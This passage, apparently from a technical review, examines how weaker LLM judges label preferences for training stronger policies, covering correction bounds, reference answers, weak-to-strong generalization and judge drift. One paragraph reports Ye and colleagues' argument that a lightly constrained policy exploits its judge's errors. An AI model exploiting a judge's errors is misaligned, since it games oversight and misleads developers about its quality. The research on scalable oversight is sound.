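Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers helped. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge on MMLU, the factor rose slightly above 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below 2 in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem does not depend on which models a developer uses.

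Win rates need a separate calculation, because two excellent policies may each win half their comparisons. If wins are evenly split and the judge flips labels at random with rate ε, ρ is 1 − 2ε. The saving factor is then 1.96 at a flip rate of 15%, 1.10 at 35% and 1.01 at 45%. The judge saves more than half the human labels only if its flip rate is below about 14.6%, whichever model is stronger.

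### What the theorem implies for training

The theorem concerns estimating a score, so it does not establish how many human labels a developer needs to train a good policy. Training is a different problem because it involves many quantities at once, can tolerate some bias, and lets the policy apply what it learns from one comparison to others.

The S/n floor on the variance of corrected gradients implies a similar limit. With correction, n human labels are equivalent to at most n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone, where ρ is now the correlation between the human-label and judge-label gradients. But Dorner and colleagues prove only for scores that a weak judge's ρ² is at most one half, so applying that bound to gradients is an inference.

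At the start of DPO training, every margin is zero, so a random flip reverses a comparison's gradient without changing its size. The correlation ρ between the gradients from the judge's labels and the human labels is then at most 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 35%, even an unlimited pool of judge-labeled comparisons reduces the variance of an unbiased gradient by no more than 9%. If the best weight on the judge's labels were known exactly, 300 human-checked comparisons with the correction would be about as useful as 330 without it.

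This differs from the earlier figure, in which 50,000 labels with 35% flips were worth 4,500 clean ones, because rDPO assumes flips are random and takes their rate as known, so it can use the whole pool. Methods that subtract the measured gap make neither assumption and have to estimate the effect of the judge's errors from the checked comparisons alone. Assuming a simple pattern of errors can therefore make the result much more precise, but it will still be wrong if the pattern is wrong or the rate is out of date.

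### Ways to get better labels

The most direct remedy is to have people check the policy's current answers. About 100 new comparisons are enough to detect a rise in the flip rate from 15% to 35%, since the new estimate would have a margin of error of about 9 points. Detecting a rise from 15% to 20% with 80% power takes about 430 comparisons. A strong correction needs a larger set than detecting a rise does. The developer would repeat the check for each new round of answers.

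Fresh checks help only if people can judge the new answers, so the developer should also test whether they can. One way is to have people judge the policy's answers to questions that have answer keys, as Wen and colleagues did. Planted mistakes may be a poor substitute, because people may find them easier to spot than the policy's own. Annotators may also need more than a few minutes per comparison.

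A reference answer can help a judge that could not answer the question on its own. Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Judges then chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
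|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With evenly split choices and no ties, a kappa of 0.30 would mean a flip rate of 35%, and a kappa of 0.83 would mean about 8.5%. Under the (1 − 2ε)² rule, each label on those questions would be worth almost eight times as much with the expert's reference.

Experts took about an hour to write and verify each question and its reference. That would be impractical for 50,000 different prompts, but one reference can serve many comparisons. Collecting 50,000 comparisons from 500 prompts, with 100 comparisons each, would take about 500 hours of expert work. Experts may also be able to verify a model's answer instead of writing their own. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, and 0.46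 without a reference.

References need to be verified, because deliberately wrong ones reduced kappa to 0.21. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had invalid reasoning. References are less useful for creative writing or advice, where many answers can be good. Even when the questions were designed to have clear answers and the three annotators could see the reference, they agreed unanimously on only 54% of responses.

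Dividing a judgement into smaller checks can also help. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system of five judges for mathematical proofs. One checks the final answer, and the other four each look for a particular kind of faulty step. Together they matched human labels with an F1 score of 0.93, though they still missed some errors that required deep understanding to detect.

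This approach requires a task that divides into checkable parts. Someone also has to list what to check, and a weak judge may do this badly. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* makes a similar point about models that write their own specifications. It notes that training, outside signals or combining several models can improve a model's checks, but that all of these add information the model did not have. A developer could also get such information from the human-checked set, by finding the errors that the judge misses and adding a check for each common type.

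A stronger judge is the simplest replacement if one exists. Zhou and colleagues found that judging accuracy on problems of medium difficulty rose steadily with the judge's own ability, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%. GPT-4o's advantage as a judge over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank when the answers came from strong models, because both judges missed most of the errors. A developer should therefore compare judges on the policy's current answers before paying for a more expensive one.

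For the most capable policies, there may be no stronger model to use as the judge. The judge would then need an advantage the policy lacked when it wrote the answer, such as a verified reference or the ability to run the code.

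## What experiments show about policies stronger than their judges

Researchers usually study weak judges by having a small model label examples for a larger one. They also have trusted labels for the same examples, so they can check what the larger model learned. In most of these experiments, they use the trusted labels to train the judge instead of correcting its errors.

### Early results on reward models

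Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on trusted labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on its labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on trusted labels, as a ceiling. Their main measure is

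gap recovered = (student's accuracy − judge's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − judge's accuracy).

If the judge were right 60% of the time and the ceiling model 75%, a student at 61.5% would have recovered 10% of the gap.

On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak judges, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest judges but over 40% when student and judge were close in size. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

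Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling was harder. Random mistakes in the test labels cannot explain it, because they shrink both differences in the formula by the same factor, 1 − 2h, where h is the human error rate. Two of their experiments offer clues:

- **Overfitting to the judge:** When the student was much larger than the judge, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best point, as measured by trusted labels, recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap. The researchers call this cheating because their setup assumes no trusted labels, but a developer with a human-checked set could do it.
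- **Hard-to-elicit knowledge:** Before training on the judge's labels, some students learned to predict the text of the prompts and answers, without any preferences. This recovered another 10 to 20 points. Combined with early stopping, it brought recovery to 30–40%, similar to the other tasks. The larger models may therefore have known more about good answers than the judge's labels alone could bring out.

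### Tao and Li: a small judge for larger policies

Weak judges looked much more useful when Tao and Li (2024) trained policies instead of reward models in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. Their judge, OPT-125M, had 125 million parameters, while the policies had 1.3 to 13 billion.

Tao and Li split about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF into two parts. They trained the judge on the human labels in the first part, then used it to label the second. They trained each policy to imitate the answers the judge preferred, then trained it with DPO on the judge's labels. The human labels therefore affected these policies only through the judge. For comparison, they trained other policies on the original human labels for the second part.

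A separate reward model scored the policies' answers. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy averaged 4.84 with the judge's labels and 4.63 with human labels, up from about 2.2 before any training. Over five other random splits, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 0.23. The gap was larger for Mistral-7B, which averaged 7.90 with the judge's labels and 7.19 with human labels. Two other reward models gave similar results. GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 prompts for each of five policies, and it preferred the answers from each kind of training about half the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. No people evaluated the answers.

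This is surprising because the judge matched the human labels on only 60.6% of comparisons. When Tao and Li randomly flipped human labels to produce the same agreement rate, the policy scored only 3.91. Even a policy trained only on comparisons where the judge disagreed with people scored 4.01, while one trained on randomly chosen reversed labels scored 1.53.

The judge's errors did less damage than random errors would have because they fell mainly on close comparisons. The reward model scored the answers people chose 1.52 higher on average than the ones they rejected. For the judge's choices, the gap was 1.23, or 81% as large. Randomly flipping people's choices at the judge's error rate would have reduced the gap to 21% of its original size. When the judge disagreed with people, the reward model scored the judge's choice higher 44.3% of the time. Some of these cases may be human mistakes,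 but a bias shared by the judge and the reward model would produce the same result.

The judge still worked well when trained on only a sixteenth of the comparisons, about 6,250 human labels. This does not contradict the factor-of-two theorem, which concerns unbiased estimates of a score. Tao and Li did not train a policy directly on those labels, so the result also does not show that the judge was worth using.

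### Weighting labels by the judge's confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, included that human-only baseline. They trained small judges on human labels and weighted each judge label by

weight = 2p − 1,

where p is the probability the judge gives to its own choice. A label with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with p = 0.55 gets 0.1. If the judge's confidence is accurate, this weight equals 1 − 2ε for that comparison. At a margin of zero, the weighted label pushes exactly as hard as a softened label would. But a softened label stops raising the margin once the policy is as confident as the judge, whereas a weighted one keeps pushing.

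On HH-RLHF, CW-DPO, the DPO version of the method, did better than DPO trained on the human-labelled part alone at every split tested. With human labels for 20% of the data (about 34,000 comparisons), it scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for DPO trained on human labels for the whole dataset. The judges' labels matched the human labels on only about 64% of these comparisons.

The weights themselves seem to matter. With Qwen models, the average score was 72.7% with these weights but 69.4% with weights of p, which only range from 0.5 to 1. On unweighted judge labels, switching from DPO to rDPO, which assumes a single flip rate, lowered the average score from 57.9% to 55.5% for a 13-billion-parameter OPT policy and from 74.8% to 74.6% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy. With confidence weights, the same switch raised the OPT policy's score from 60.3% to 62.7% and the Qwen policy's from 75.6%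 to 77.3%.

These scores are hard to compare with those for human labels because the policies had different starting points. Each score is how often a reward model prefers the trained policy's answer to the same policy's answer before DPO. Before DPO, policies trained on human labels had imitated the answers people preferred, while the others had imitated the judge's choices. Afzali and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. CW-DPO's advantage over human-only training may partly come from the additional prompts and answers it trains on.

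### When preference training stops helping

Weak comparisons were much less useful in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025), which tested mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. A larger model learned to imitate example answers written by a smaller one, and was already better than the smaller model after this step. The smaller model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, but several rounds of DPO on these comparisons brought little or no improvement.

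DPO worked well on mathematics when an answer key supplied the comparisons, so the method itself was not the problem. With the judge's labels, it helped only when the penalty β was within a narrow range of high values. Ye and colleagues argue that a low penalty lets the policy exploit the judge's errors, while a high one keeps the policy from changing enough to unlearn its earlier mistakes. An equal mix of answer-key and judge labels gave intermediate results.

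The judge's training may also have contributed. It was trained to tell correct examples from a small model's poor answers, but then had to compare two answers from a larger model. The task matters too, because choosing the wrong answer in a close dialogue comparison may do little harm, while in mathematics it can reward a wrong solution. No experiment has separated these explanations.

As an alternative, Ye and colleagues used the comparisons to improve the example answers. They replaced an original example with the larger model's answer when the judge preferred that answer, replacing at most 15% of examples per round. They then trained a fresh model on the revised examples. This did better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model size, and also in a test where people had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. In that test, DPO behaved much as it had with reliable comparisons, so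 people were probably still good judges of these answers despite the time limit.

Even when a student outperforms its judge, the advantage may not carry over to other data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from judges with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons was 1.48 points more accurate than its judge on held-out comparisons from that dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

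One proposed remedy, ANCHOR, penalises changes to the student's internal representations. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. However, one ANCHOR student trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.61 points less accurate than its judge on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons.

In some of these tests, the larger model was barely stronger than the judge. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap, so if the judge did better than chance, the gap was at most about 3 points. Training the judge had also required trusted labels for half of the training data, and training a ceiling model on trusted labels for the other half would take no more human effort. Le and colleagues report that on the original dataset, students often only matched or approached the ceiling. Training the larger model directly on the human labels might therefore have worked about as well.

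### How long a trained judge stays accurate

A judge trained on older models' answers is less accurate on newer models' answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on competition mathematics. The older models solved 17–26% of the problems and the newer ones 42–50%. Each comparison contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so the trusted labels came from an answer key.

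The table shows results for judges trained with DPO. A judge gets credit only if it picks the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Older answers | Newer answers | Newer answers, after further training | Newer answers, trained on them from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.4% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
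| Mistral-24B | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Trained judges' accuracy fell by 1.6 to 5.5 points on newer answers. Some of this drop probably reflects harder comparisons, because the same models without judge training also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower. The benefit of retraining is clearer because the judges were compared on the same answers. Training a new judge on newer answers raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.0 points, which recovered the whole drop. With a different training method, Ministral-8B gained 7.6 points.

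Training the old judge further on newer answers took fewer resources but recovered much less, between 0 and 3.3 points. A judge trained from scratch was still about 4 points more accurate in all three cases, so the accuracy figures do not support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that further training removes most of the advantage of starting again.

The size of the problem depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining raised it by 1.3 to 4.4 points. Judges also scored up to 10.2 points higher on questions they had seen in training, even when the answers were new, so a test that reuses training questions can make a judge look much better than it is.

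Each mathematics judge was trained on about 70,000 labelled comparisons, so these results do not show that a small human-checked set is enough to retrain a judge.

### Four questions about the evidence

A direct test of correction with a weaker judge would need a policy that is better than the judge at the task, real judge errors, trusted labels that correct those errors, and human-only training as a baseline. The last row of the table refers to ABC-Align's test with weak reward models as judges.

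| Study | Was the policy better than the judge? | Were the errors real? | Did trusted labels correct them? | Was there a human-only baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Yes, but reward models only | Yes | No, they trained the judge | No, only a ceiling |
| Tao and Li | Much larger, but not tested as a judge | Yes | No, they trained the judge | No |
| Afzali and colleagues | Much larger, but not tested as a judge | Yes | Partly, through the judge's confidence | Yes |
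| Ye and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, one test mixed them in | No |
| Le and colleagues | Sometimes barely, and reward models only | Yes | No, they trained the judge | Roughly, through the ceiling |
| Singh and colleagues | No policy trained | Yes | Partly, by retraining the judge | No |
| Frankel and colleagues | In two of three cases, but reward models only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies meets all four conditions. Neither does DB-DPO, whose experiments used constructed biases and had no human-only baseline.

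No experiment in the table corrected a weaker judge's real errors with only a few hundred labels. For policies, the closest is the study by Afzali and colleagues, which suggests that tens of thousands of human labels can be more useful for training a small judge than for training the policy directly, at least as scored by a reward model. For reward models, the closest is ABC-Align's test, which supports correcting real errors with about 4,000 trusted labels.

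The results are least encouraging when the larger model was clearly better than its judge. Burns and colleagues recovered little of the performance gap between the weaker and stronger models in reward modelling, and Ye and colleagues gained almost nothing from DPO. Neither study used trusted labels to correct the judge, so correction might have improved both results.
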